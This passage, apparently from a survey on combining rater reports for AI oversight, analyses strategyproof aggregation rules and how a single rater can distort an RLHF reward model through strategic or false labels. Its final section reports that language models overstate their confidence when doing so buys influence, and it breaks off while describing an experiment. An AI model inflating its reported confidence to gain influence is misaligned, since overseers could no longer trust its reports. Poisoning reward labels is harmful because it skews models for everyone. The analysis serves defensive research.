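An overseer who wants to err on the side of caution can therefore use the second-highest report without giving anyone a reason to misreport.

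Moulin proved that if a rule uses only the reported targets, treats all raters alike and returns the shared number when all raters agree, then it is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences only if it is a median with phantoms. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, trace this to a property called uncompromisingness. Under a strategyproof rule, a rater whose report is below the result could report 0 instead without changing the result, and a rater whose report is above it could likewise report 100. If either switch changed the result, someone with suitable preferences would gain by misreporting. The rule is therefore determined by the values it returns when some raters report 0 and the rest report 100, and those values are the phantoms.

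The theorem has a small exception. In *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010) show that if raters mind an overshoot exactly as much as an equal undershoot, a few more rules are strategyproof. These are medians with phantoms in which the result can jump at certain points.

### How honest raters can reach the strategic average

The phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80 are the means when one, two, three or four of the five raters report 100 and the others report 0. Using these phantoms gives a result of 35, the same as the strategic average. Renault and Trannoy found that the two always agree.

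Under the mean rule, the average in the example would be 20 if the fifth rater reported 100 and the rest reported 0, and 40 if the fourth also reported 100. The fourth rater's target of 35 lies between these values, so she can choose a report that brings the average exactly to her target. If nobody's target lay between them, the average would settle at one of the two values. The median with evenly spaced phantoms relies on the same comparison, but raters only have to state their targets.

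Jennings and colleagues call this rule the linear median. On a scale from 0 to 100, the result is the highest number y for which at least y% of the raters report y or more. In the example, two of the five raters, or 40%, report at least 35. Only one, or 20%, reports anything higher, so the result is 35.

The overseer gets the same number under both rules, but she sees reports of 0, 0, 0, 75 and 100 under the mean rule and 5, 10, 20, 35 and 90 under the linear median. With the linear median, her raters also don't have to guess what their colleagues will do.

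Jennings and colleagues show that the linear median is the only strategyproof rule that is proportional, meaning that if 30% of the raters report 100 and the rest report 0, the result is 30. They also show that it is the best strategyproof rule for minimizing the squared distances between the result and the raters' targets, if all targets on the scale are equally likely. The mean of honest reports minimizes these squared distances, so the linear median is in this sense the closest strategyproof substitute for it.

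Like the strategic mean, it is inaccurate near the ends of the scale, where an honest average of 1% can become 10%. The result also depends on where the scale ends. If the scale in the running example ran to 200, the phantoms would be 40, 80, 120 and 160, and the same five reports would give 40 instead of 35. On a scale with no maximum, such as one for damages, the overseer has no obvious place to put the phantoms.

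### Why dropping the extremes is not enough

A rater can influence a trimmed mean even with a report that is thrown away, because that report affects which others are counted. Many organisers choose a trimmed mean expecting otherwise, which Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, call a common misconception. In their example, which uses a real day's rates, seven banks submitted rates for the Australian-dollar version of LIBOR, and the organisers dropped the highest and lowest. If the lowest bank had matched the highest, its new rate would also have been dropped. But the second-lowest rate, 3.99%, would have been dropped as the new lowest, and the previous highest, 4.03%, would have counted, raising the average of the middle five by 0.008 percentage points.

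Using rates from 2005 to 2012, Eisl and colleagues estimated how far a single bank could move each benchmark. The average was 0.011 percentage points on the Australian panel of 7 banks, 0.0045 on the dollar panel of 18, and 0.0017 on the panel of 43 that set Euribor, a similar benchmark for the euro. Even such small changes could be valuable, since Deutsche Bank calculated in 2008 that it stood to gain or lose €68 million for every 0.01 percentage points. Taking the median would have reduced one bank's influence by about a third but would not have removed it, because a bank that profits from a higher rate has a target above its true borrowing cost.

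In *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) worked out how raters with fixed targets should report under a trimmed mean. They looked for strong equilibria, in which no group of raters can all gain by changing their reports together. In these equilibria, as long as at least two reports remain after trimming, all raters with targets below the result report 0 and all those with targets above it report 100.

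The result is again a median with phantoms. If the overseer drops d reports at each end, the phantoms are

αⱼ = 100 × (j − d) / (n − 2d), for j from 1 to n − 1

with negative values replaced by 0 and values above 100 replaced by 100. This is the trimmed mean when j raters report 100 and the rest report 0. If the overseer drops the highest and lowest of five reports, the phantoms are 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100. The table compares the rules in the running example.

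| Rule | Honest result | Reports in equilibrium | Result in equilibrium | Total distance from targets | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32 | 0, 0, 0, 75, 100 | 35 | 125 | 55 |
| One report dropped at each end | 21.7 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 33.3 | 123.3 | 56.7 |
| Median | 20 | 5, 10, 20, 35, 90 | 20 | 110 | 70 |

Exaggeration raises the mean by 3 points and the trimmed mean by almost 12. An overseer who trims because she distrusts extreme reports would therefore get almost the same result as with the mean, and would see even more extreme reports.

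The last two columns show that as the overseer drops more reports, the equilibrium result moves closer to the middle rater's target and further from the middle of the scale. Louis and colleagues (2023) conclude that trimming makes raters better off on average but the worst-off rater worse off. In the example, the worst-off rater is the fifth, who thinks the risk is 90.

### Testing trimmed means in the laboratory

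Their experiment compared the three rules with 135 students at the University of Cyprus, who played in groups of five, with 45 students under each rule. In each of about 80 rounds, every student received a new target from 1 to 100 and earned 100 points minus the distance between her target and the group's result. All five targets were public. The students had a little over 20 seconds to vote, during which they could see each other's votes change and revise their own.

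The table gives average distances in points. The first two rows are about the group's result, and the rest show how far students' votes were from their own targets.

| Distance | Mean | One vote dropped at each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result from the equilibrium | 4.6 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Result from the honest result | 8.5 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| All students' votes from their targets | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
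| Student with the middle target | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Students with the second- and fourth-highest targets | 22.5 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| Students with the highest and lowest targets | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |

Dropping two of the five votes made the students barely more honest than they were under the mean, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Most votes under both rules were at an end of the scale. Louis and colleagues modelled the results under both rules as a mixture of the strategic and honest predictions, and the strategic prediction had a weight of 77%.

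The students with the highest and lowest targets exaggerated slightly less under trimming. If everyone else is honest, the organiser drops their votes anyway, so they have nothing to gain from exaggerating. The student with the second-highest target still has a reason to exaggerate. In the running example, if the others are honest, the fourth rater can bring the trimmed mean to 35 by reporting 75.

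Under the median, the student in the middle was almost perfectly honest, and her vote determined the result. Students at the edges were no more honest than under the mean, since their votes seldom affected the result. An overseer who uses a median can therefore trust the result more than the individual reports.

The design made strategic voting easy, because students knew everyone's targets and could see how their votes changed the result. The researchers also chose sets of targets for which the three rules should give different results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that trimming leaves the incentive in place, but it doesn't show how much people would exaggerate on a panel that reports only once and in private.

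### Trimming on the ski slopes

Professional judges may react differently. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied freeski halfpipe, where judges score each run from 0 to 100, in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*. Until the 2018/19 season, the organisers averaged the scores of five judges. They then used six judges, or occasionally seven, and dropped the highest and lowest scores. The researchers analysed 29,383 scores from World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games before and after the change.

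Before the change, judges gave athletes from their own country 0.365 points more than the other judges did for the same run. Afterwards, the difference was 0.125 points and no longer statistically significant. Judges also became less likely to give a compatriot the panel's highest score. Before the change, they did so in 28% of cases, when 20% would be expected by chance. Afterwards, they did so for 19% of men's runs and 21% of women's, when about 17% would be expected.

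This is the first evidence from real panels that trimming makes judges fairer, but it is weak. The drop of 0.24 points has a standard error of 0.17, so it could be due to chance. The bias fell significantly in men's finals, from 0.64 to 0.11 points, but barely changed in women's finals. From 2019/20, the organisers also used an automatic alert when judges' scores were unusually far apart, which could have discouraged favouritism. Krumer and colleagues calculate that the larger panel could explain a reduction of at most 20%, but they found one of 66%.

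A judge who cared only about the result would still give her compatriot the highest possible score after the change, because doing so would push another judge's high score into the average. Krumer and colleagues suggest that judges also want to look unbiased. The official results show each dropped score crossed out next to the judge's number, so a judge who favours a compatriot risks public embarrassment. That would also explain why favouritism did not fall after the figure skating reform described earlier, which introduced trimming but made the marks anonymous.

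If reputation explains the improvement, trimming may also discourage honest outliers. Franaszek and Lewandowski (2025), in *Consensus Seeking*, model a contest in which the organisers ignore the juror whose scores are furthest from the average. This gives jurors a reason to score closer to the average and is likely to reduce manipulation when their preferences are already similar. On an AI safety panel, however, the member furthest from the average may be the only one who has found a serious flaw.

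### Combining whole distributions

Experts on risk often report more than one number, such as a probability for each of several levels of harm. Taking the median for each level and rescaling the medians to add up to 100% allows some manipulation, as the normalized median did in the Karlsruhe laboratory.

*Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) solves this by working with thresholds. For each threshold, the overseer adds up the probability each expert gives to levels up to that threshold, then takes a median of the experts' totals, with or without phantoms. Each expert's totals never fall from one threshold to the next, so the medians never fall either, and the overseer can turn the medians back into a valid distribution.

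A rule is level-strategyproof if misreporting never lets an expert bring the panel's probability of staying below a threshold closer to her own. Laraki and Varloot designed such rules for cases where the overseer can't pay for accuracy because the event is too far in the future or too catastrophic. The table gives an example with three experts and three levels of harm, with probabilities in percent.

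| | Minor | Serious | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Second expert | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Third expert | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Mean | 50 | 21.7 | 28.3 |
| Median at each threshold | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Linear median at each threshold | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

If the third expert puts all 100 points on catastrophe, the mean probability of catastrophe rises from 28.3% to 41.7%. The results of the other two rules don't change.

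The choice between these two rules matters most when experts are certain of different outcomes. If two experts are certain that the harm will be minor and a third is certain that it will be catastrophic, the median gives catastrophe no probability, while the linear median gives it a third, as the mean would. Laraki and Varloot prove that the linear median is the only level-strategyproof rule that always matches the mean in such cases.

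But the linear median can give zero probability to an outcome that every expert thinks possible. Suppose that three experts divide their points among the three levels as 60, 10 and 30, as 10, 20 and 70, and as 20, 12 and 68. The linear median is 33.3 at both thresholds, so the panel's probability of serious harm, the middle level, is zero, although each expert gives it at least 10%. The ordinary median would give it 12%.

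The guarantee also depends on how experts judge whether the panel's distribution is close to their own. Level-strategyproof rules suit experts who think in thresholds and so consider mistaking minor harm for catastrophic harm worse than mistaking it for serious harm. Other experts might add up the differences at each level, regardless of how the levels are ordered. Laraki and Varloot prove that with four or more levels, if a rule must give no probability to a level that all the experts rule out, only a dictatorship is strategyproof for both kinds of expert.

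### What a median costs

If raters are honest, a median usually wastes some of their information. Cohensius and colleagues give a formula that goes back to Laplace for the variance of the median of a large sample from a symmetric distribution:

variance of the median ≈ 1 / (4n f²)

Here f is the distribution's density at its centre. For a normal distribution with variance σ², the variance of the median is π/2 × σ²/n, about 57% more than the variance of the mean. So the median of about 157 raters' reports is as precise as the mean of 100.

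The median's precision relative to the mean depends on how reports are distributed. If they are spread evenly over the scale, the median has three times the variance of the mean. If most are close together and a few are far away, the median can have the lower variance. Adding raters narrows the difference in either case. With normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error on a panel of 34 is 3.4 points for the mean and 4.3 for the median. An overseer who expects exaggeration to shift the mean by several points might accept that difference.

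A larger panel doesn't help if the distribution is skewed, because the mean and median then converge to different values. An overseer who wants to know the expected damage from an AI system needs the mean of the possible losses, and a few very large losses can account for most of that mean.

Because the median ignores how far each expert's report is from the result, it can also be unstable on a divided panel. If 51 of 100 experts report 0 and the other 49 report 100, the median is 0. If two of the 51 switch to 100, the median jumps to 100, while the mean and the linear median both move only from 49 to 51.

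Finally, a median can leave a panel stuck at a result that most raters dislike. If all five raters in the example report 70, the median is 70, and no rater can change it alone. These reports are a Nash equilibrium even though four of the five want a result of 35 or less. Louis and colleagues show that any number can be an equilibrium result under a median or any trimmed mean. They consider such equilibria implausible because the raters would have to coordinate to reach them, and because those who dislike the result could change it together. Under the median, a rater also loses nothing by reporting her target, and doing so could help change the result if others do the same. But AI judges built on the same model may give the same default score without coordinating, and a judge that considered only its own influence would have no reason to be the first to change.

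### When raters learn from each other

The proof that the median is strategyproof assumes that each rater knows her target before she reports. A rater who wants the most accurate result doesn't know her target, because the best estimate also depends on what her colleagues have seen.

In the earlier example with normal distributions, raters who want accuracy still exaggerate when the overseer takes the median. Each of the five raters sees a signal of the truth, and her belief is half that signal. Her report matters only when it is the middle one. If her colleagues follow the same strategy, two of them have then seen higher signals and two have seen lower ones, which makes her own signal more trustworthy than it would be alone. In equilibrium she therefore reports about 0.78 times her signal instead of half. The expected squared error is 0.22, compared with 0.17 when raters report strategically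 under the mean rule.

Committee members often have information that is useful to each other but partly conflicting aims. *Collective decisions with interdependent valuations* compares the mean and the median for such groups and suggests the council of the European Central Bank as an application. Rosar's result in favour of the mean, described earlier, holds for any number of members, however strongly their preferred decisions depend on each other's information. In large groups, it also holds for many non-uniform distributions.

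But the result assumes that the organisers choose the best possible set of allowed reports, and they may not know enough about the members' information and aims to do that. Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2023) add in *Voting with interdependent values* that what members learn from each other depends on the voting procedure. This effect can matter as much as the procedure's resistance to misreporting.

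### The case for keeping the mean

Defenders of the mean can argue that it gives good results even when raters exaggerate. If everyone exaggerates fully, the mean equals the linear median, which is an attractive strategyproof rule. If everyone is honest, the mean minimizes the sum of squared distances to the raters' targets. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of panel she has might reasonably choose the mean because it does well with both.

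Renault and Trannoy defend the mean because it protects minorities. On the large panel described earlier, where 30% of raters want a figure above 30, the strategic average is 30, but the median could be 0. Louis and colleagues add that an organiser who wants a moderate result may do best not to trim, because the equilibrium result under the mean is never further from the middle of the scale than the result under a trimmed mean.

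The defence is weaker when only some raters exaggerate. In the running example, the mean is still 35 if only the two highest raters exaggerate, but it is 25 if only the other three do. The result depends partly on which raters are willing to misreport, and those who refuse lose influence to those who exaggerate. With the same five targets, the ordinary median is 20 and the linear median is 35. Raters lose nothing by being honest under either rule.

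## Can one rater distort a reward model trained on pooled feedback?

Medians and trimmed means apply when raters report numbers, but in RLHF raters usually compare two answers. The training averages their choices only implicitly, but one rater can still shift the result. Her influence is usually limited to her share of the labels. It can grow much larger if the developer estimates each rater's preferences separately before averaging them, or if later training turns a slight bias in the reward into consistent behavior.

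### From a comparison to a trained model

The developer fits the reward model's scores, r, to the raters' choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the model predicts that a rater will choose A half the time. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises that to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%.

The averaging happens when the reward model is fitted to the raters' labels. Suppose four of five raters choose A and one chooses B. If nothing else constrains the scores, the best fit scores A 1.39 higher than B, which predicts that 80% of raters will choose A. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that when a developer pools labels without recording who gave them, the labels affect the trained model's behaviour only through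 such percentages.

The last stage, which trains the language model to earn high scores, can magnify a small lean. Suppose ten raters don't care whether an answer uses bullet points, so they choose at random between answers that differ only in this respect. An eleventh always chooses the bullet points. On average they win 6 of 11 comparisons, and the reward model gives them a slightly higher score, with odds of 1.2 to 1. Developers commonly penalise the language model for straying from its original behaviour, and a coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best trade-off is

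new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

A model that originally used bullet points half the time will use them 55% of the time when β is 1 and 86% of the time when β is 0.1. So one rater in eleven can largely decide a matter on which the others have no preference.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

In a Borda count, each option earns a point for every option that a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that standard RLHF implicitly combines raters' preferences in this way. This happens because, if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by how many comparisons they won.

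Suppose five raters compare four answers, A, B, C and D, in all six possible pairs. Three raters rank them A, B, C, D from best to worst. The other two agree except that they prefer B to A. One of these two falsely labels A as worse than both C and D.

| Answer | Wins if everyone is honest | Wins if one rater misreports |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 11 |
| B | 12 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

B now has the highest score, although three of the five raters prefer A. The dishonest rater achieved this just by reporting that A was worse than answers that were never going to win. She did not have to lie about A and B, the only comparison she cared about.

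### How one rater can do a lot of harm

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models raters who try to steer the trained model. Each rater's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as accuracy or length. The developer gives each rater a fixed set of comparisons. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with her true weights, while a strategic rater chooses as if she had different weights. She cares about how the trained model behaves, not about the reward model. The developer wants to maximize the raters' average satisfaction.

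In the simplest example, one rater cares only about the first of two features and the other only about the second. The model chooses between two answers. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, and answer B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both raters are honest, the model gives answer A. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, the model gives answer B. Her satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

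She can do more harm by pretending to care about something that matters to nobody. The table shows their construction with example weights. Ten raters care only about accuracy, and the eleventh cares only about mentions of her company, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points, but she labels as if they were all she cared about, with a weight of 10.

| | Accuracy | Company mentions | Bullet points | Total satisfaction | Total the developer infers |
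|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| Second answer | 0 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 9.95 |

The model gives the second answer. The strategic rater gains 0.1, and the others together lose 9.9. Overstating her real interest in company mentions would not have worked, because there are so few that even a weight of 10 would have added only 1 to the second answer's total, whereas the bullet points are a large enough feature for exaggeration to change the result.

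This example uses a method, proposed by Zhong and colleagues in 2024, that estimates each rater's weights and maximizes the raters' average satisfaction. The example also depends on the honest raters having mild preferences. With a weight of 1, each of the ten chooses the first answer over the second only 73% of the time, while the strategic rater almost always chooses the second. Because she is so consistent, the method estimates that her preference is ten times as strong as theirs. If the developer pooled everyone's labels on these two answers, 66% would still favor the first, because pooling limits each rater's influence to her share of the labels, however strong her preference seems.

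### Why no strategyproof method is always good

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can provide only 1/k of the satisfaction that the best model would, even with more labels.

The proof treats RLHF as an election in which raters vote on answers. Each answer has its own feature, so raters can rank the answers in any order. A rater's satisfaction is 1 with her favourite answer, just under 1 with her second choice, and close to 0 with the rest. A strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must either be a dictatorship or never choose more than two of the answers.

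Suppose the method always follows the first of five raters. She likes A best and B almost as much, while the other four like B best and A least. The method chooses A, for a total satisfaction of about 1, although B would have given almost 5. A method that can choose only two of the answers does even worse when all five raters favour others. Randomizing doesn't avoid the problem either. By a related theorem, a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of these two kinds of rule, and every such mixture does badly on a panel constructed in the proof, where each rater has a different favourite but all share the same second choice.

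This is a worst case, and a developer can escape it if raters' preferences have more structure, as with single-peaked preferences on a scale.

### Taking the median of raters' preferences

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, replaces the average of the raters' weights with a median. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate.) It works as follows:

1. For each rater, estimate the weights that best explain her choices.
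2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that are also consistent with her choices, since the labels are limited and noisy.
3. Take one set of weights from each rater's range and find the median weight for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination to get all the medians that the data allow.
4. Judge each way the model could behave by the median that makes it look worst.
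5. Choose the behaviour that does best on this pessimistic test.

In the example with eleven raters, the average weight on bullet points is 0.91, but the median is 0. The median weight on accuracy is 1, so the model gives the accurate answer.

The method is approximately strategyproof. A rater may still gain a little by misreporting, because errors in the estimates can change the median. The limit on her gain is proportional to

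κ × √(d / n)

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she labels, so labelling four times as many halves the limit. The factor κ is larger if her comparisons provide little information about some of the ways the model could behave. This guarantee requires good data about all of those behaviours, because a lie could push the model towards any of them, whereas ordinary guarantees for RLHF require good data only about the best behaviour.

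The method also approaches the best possible model as the number of raters (k) and the number of labels from each (n) both grow. But the guaranteed limit on its shortfall includes a term proportional to k/√n. To keep that term constant when the number of raters doubles, the developer needs four times as many labels from each rater, or eight times as many in total.

The guarantee rests on the strong assumption that the model can raise or lower each feature, on average, without affecting the others. Under that assumption, the model maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each one whose median weight is negative, so the earlier argument for the median applies to each feature separately. But real features conflict. For example, an answer can't be both exhaustive and short. The method also assumes that the developer knows which features matter and that satisfaction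 is a weighted sum of them.

Another weakness of the convergence result is that its proof treats the median and average of the raters' weights as approaching the same value on a large panel, which may not happen if the weights are skewed. Suppose 90% of raters slightly like a flippant tone, with a weight of 0.05, and 10% strongly dislike it, with a weight of −1. The median is 0.05 however many raters take part, but the average is −0.055, so a model that maximized satisfaction would avoid the tone.

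### When labels carry only a direction

Wojtowicz and colleagues study what happens after developers have learned the raters' preferences. They assume that satisfaction is a weighted sum of features, that the training questions resemble those the model will face in use, and that the model chooses between two answers with the probability their scores imply. Under these assumptions, ordinary pooled RLHF gives everyone the same expected satisfaction as a lottery that, for each question, randomly picks one of the people who labeled it and copies her choice.

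If every rater always chooses the answer she prefers, her labels show which answer she prefers but not how strongly. RLHF is then strategyproof, because a false label can only make the lottery over answers more likely to select the one she likes less. If each rater supplies the same share of the labels on every question, the result is a random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen rater's preference determines the answer.

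If raters choose less consistently when their preferences are weaker, a rater can always shift the labels further toward her preferred option by exaggerating. A rater whose preference for A corresponds to a score gap of 1 chooses A 73% of the time when she answers honestly. On a panel of five, she can raise A's share of the labels by about 5.4 percentage points by always choosing it. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as preferences get stronger, because a rater with a gap of 5 already chooses A 99.3% of the time.

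The rater's most effective misreport here is to choose the answer she prefers every time, which most people would call an honest reply to the question she was asked. It counts as misreporting only because the theory treats her hesitation as information about how much she cares.

This result differs from the Borda example, where a rater gained from false labels that showed only which answer she preferred, because the developer uses the scores differently. In the lottery, the model will have to choose between A and C, so a rater who falsely labels A as worse than C loses more from that choice than she gains elsewhere. The model in the Borda example gives only the highest-scoring answer. It never has to choose between A and C, so the false label does her no harm. Strong optimization for a high score therefore weakens the guarantee.

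A vote that ignores how strongly people feel can also treat minorities badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all the satisfaction that the best model would provide, typically when a few people care a great deal and most people weakly prefer the opposite. They found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people, some of whom were worse off under the random dictatorship than with a model that chose at random. Ordinary RLHF and the model with the highest total satisfaction also left some people worse off.

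They show how a developer can instead set a minimum level of satisfaction for everyone, though this lowers average satisfaction. But they prove strategyproofness only for votes on each question, not for these minimums.

### Should raters give scores or comparisons?

Neither paper tests rating scales, but together they suggest that scales present a developer with a tradeoff, because a scale that lets raters show how much they care also lets them overstate it.

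Suppose ten raters judge a blunt answer and a cautious one. Nine slightly prefer the blunt answer, and their honest ratings would be 60 for it and 50 for the cautious one. The tenth thinks the blunt answer could get someone hurt, and rates it 0 and the cautious one 100.

| | Blunt answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, everyone honest | 54 | 55 |
| Average rating, one of the nine exaggerates | 58 | 50 |
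| Average rating, all nine exaggerate | 90 | 10 |
| Share of comparisons won | 90% | 10% |

If all ten raters are honest, the tenth rater's warning determines the result. If just one of the other nine exaggerates by reporting 100 and 0, that reverses the result. If all nine exaggerate, the ratings contain the same information as the comparisons.

A rating scale is worth the risk of exaggeration when raters have no stake in the result and their preferences differ greatly in strength, as they might when judging harm. When raters do have a stake, exaggeration would destroy most of the extra information a scale provides, so comparisons lose little, and they don't penalise raters who refuse to exaggerate. A comparison form that offers "slightly better" and "much better" gives raters some reason to exaggerate again if the training uses those degrees.

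Comparisons protect the developer only if she pools them. If she instead uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how strongly that rater feels, and then averages the estimates, the result again depends on strength of feeling, so a single rater can do the kind of harm described above.

### Charging raters for their influence

Some proposals ask raters for the probability that an answer is the better one, which also shows how strong their preference is. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give an example in which one rater gives the first of two answers a probability of 60% and all the others give it 20%. The developer uses a cautious rule that takes the lowest probability anyone gave each answer and rescales the two numbers to add up to 100%. If everyone is honest, the lowest numbers are 20% and 40%, so the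 first answer gets a third. If the first rater instead reports 87% (13/15), the second number falls to 13% and the first answer gets exactly 60%, which is that rater's honest estimate.

One remedy is to charge each rater for how much her report worsens the result for the others. The developer chooses the result with the smallest total distance from all the reports. Each rater then pays the difference between the others' total distance from this result and the smallest total distance they could have had without her report. This is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, and it is strategyproof.

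If distance means squared distance, the result is the mean, so the scheme would work for the five raters in the running example. Suppose a rater loses one cent for each squared point between the result and her target. If the fourth rater honestly reports 35, the mean is 32. She loses 9 cents because the mean is three points from her target, and she pays a charge of about 2 cents. If she reports 50, the mean matches her target, but the charge rises to 56 cents.

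Dissenters pay the most. The fifth rater, who sees the most danger and honestly reports 90, pays $8.41, nearly four hundred times as much as a colleague close to the average. Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could impose such charges as taxes, or that an AI company could build them into raters' pay. Either would need to know how much money a better result is worth to each rater.

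Kleine Buening and colleagues describe another approach, proposed by Hao and Duan in 2024, in which raters give feedback in sequence and the developer shifts weight over time to those who prove more accurate. As with the weighted forecasters discussed earlier, this requires a way to measure accuracy. There may be no such measure for questions of taste or values, and a rater could be given less weight simply for disagreeing.

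### Why the geometric median does not solve the problem

A developer who has estimated a set of weights for each rater might combine the sets with a geometric median, which is popular in secure machine learning. This is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the sets. With a single feature, it is the ordinary median, which is strategyproof. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) explains that it loses this property when there are two or more features.

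With the geometric median, it is as if each rater pulls the result toward her report with the same force, however far the report is from the result. The result settles where the pulls cancel. A rater cannot pull harder by exaggerating, but she can change the direction of her pull.

Suppose three raters score a model on two criteria, and each pulls the result toward her reported target with equal force. The first wants (0, 0), the second wants (0, 20), and the third wants such a high score on the first criterion that she always pulls in that direction. The result settles where the three pulls cancel, which requires them to be 120 degrees apart. If everyone reports honestly, that point is about (5.8, 10), which is 11.5 points from the second rater's target. If the second rater instead reports (0, 30), the result moves to about (8.7, 15), which is 10 points from her true target.

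That gain is modest, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that there is no general limit on how many times closer a rater can bring the result to what they want by misreporting. A rater gains most when the other raters disagree mainly along one dimension. Their best strategy is then to report a point closer to that dimension, which gives the next rater a stronger reason to do the same. The panel could end up ignoring every issue except the most divisive one.

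Such large gains require a target in a very particular place. When many raters' reports come from the same distribution, the possible gain usually has a limit that depends on that distribution. The geometric median also has an advantage over the mean, because no minority can move it wherever they like, even if they collude. It therefore protects a developer better against a few saboteurs than against a panel on which everyone wants to tilt the result.

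### Do real raters have a reason to lie?

The papers on strategic feedback mostly assume that people have a motive to distort it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect activists, companies and politicians to try to bias algorithms that recommend or remove content. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters might mislabel answers to promote views they favour. The threat is plausible, but neither paper documents a case in which raters did this to a deployed language model, and neither do Park or Wojtowicz and their colleagues.

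As discussed earlier, contractors paid per answer have little motive to exaggerate, and they usually have little power to distort the reward model. A contractor who supplies one in a thousand of the labels on a type of question can change the overall percentages by at most 0.1 points by giving false labels.

Volunteers and interest groups are a more serious concern, because they give feedback to influence the result. They can also concentrate on questions that few others rate. In the lottery that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe, a rater's influence on a question equals her share of the labels on that question. If a niche political topic attracts only 20 labels, five coordinated volunteers can supply a quarter of them. The model of Kleine Buening and colleagues rules this out because the developer decides which comparisons each rater sees, but an open feedback button lets users choose what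 to rate.

Developers who replace human raters with AI judges avoid these particular motives, but not the averaging.

### Inconsistent answers without any strategy

Labels can mislead a developer even when no rater intends it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two sets of human ratings and found that people often contradict themselves. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, though the requests differed only in wording.

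In the first dataset, PRISM, the typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to more than half of the similar pairs she rated. In the second, PluriHarms, she did so for about a third. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater had given the same exchange very different scores. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 57% of these cases and had formed one on the spot in 32%. These classifications are their interpretations, but neither pattern looks like an attempt to move an average.

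When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the more inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so removing inconsistent raters tends to raise the combined harm score.

Filtering out the inconsistent raters is harder to justify because they were also more lenient, so removing them changes whose standards count as well as how much noise the data contain. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. The verdicts were also fragile. In a simulation that drew only five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when the five came from the more consistent half of the panel, and 11 changed when they came from the less consistent half.

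A developer who noticed such shifts might mistake indecision for manipulation. The same check would also miss a campaigner who consistently marks down every answer that criticises her cause, and her share of the remaining labels would rise once inconsistent raters were filtered out.

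## Do AI agents overstate their confidence when it buys influence?

Language models overstate their confidence when a prompt tells them that reporting higher confidence will give them more influence, and rewarding them for accuracy only partly stops this. They are also often overconfident when they have nothing to gain, so high reported confidence alone doesn't show that a model is exaggerating to gain influence. Nobody seems to have tested what models report when they have an incentive to shift an average, although most of the theory covers that case.

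### Six agents compete for two places

Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct test, using 200 queries. For each query, six AI agents searched the web, and each stated how likely its result was to be relevant. A coordinator then passed on only the results of the two most confident agents. Of the six agents, two ran on Qwen3-8B, two on Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

To separate reports from beliefs, the researchers held each agent's result, evidence and initial stated confidence fixed, then asked the same model for a final confidence under three conditions. In the neutral condition, the model simply stated its confidence again. In the second, it earned one point if it was selected. In the third, it could also earn up to one point from a Brier score. Because the evidence was the same each time, any systematic difference between the conditions comes from the payoffs.

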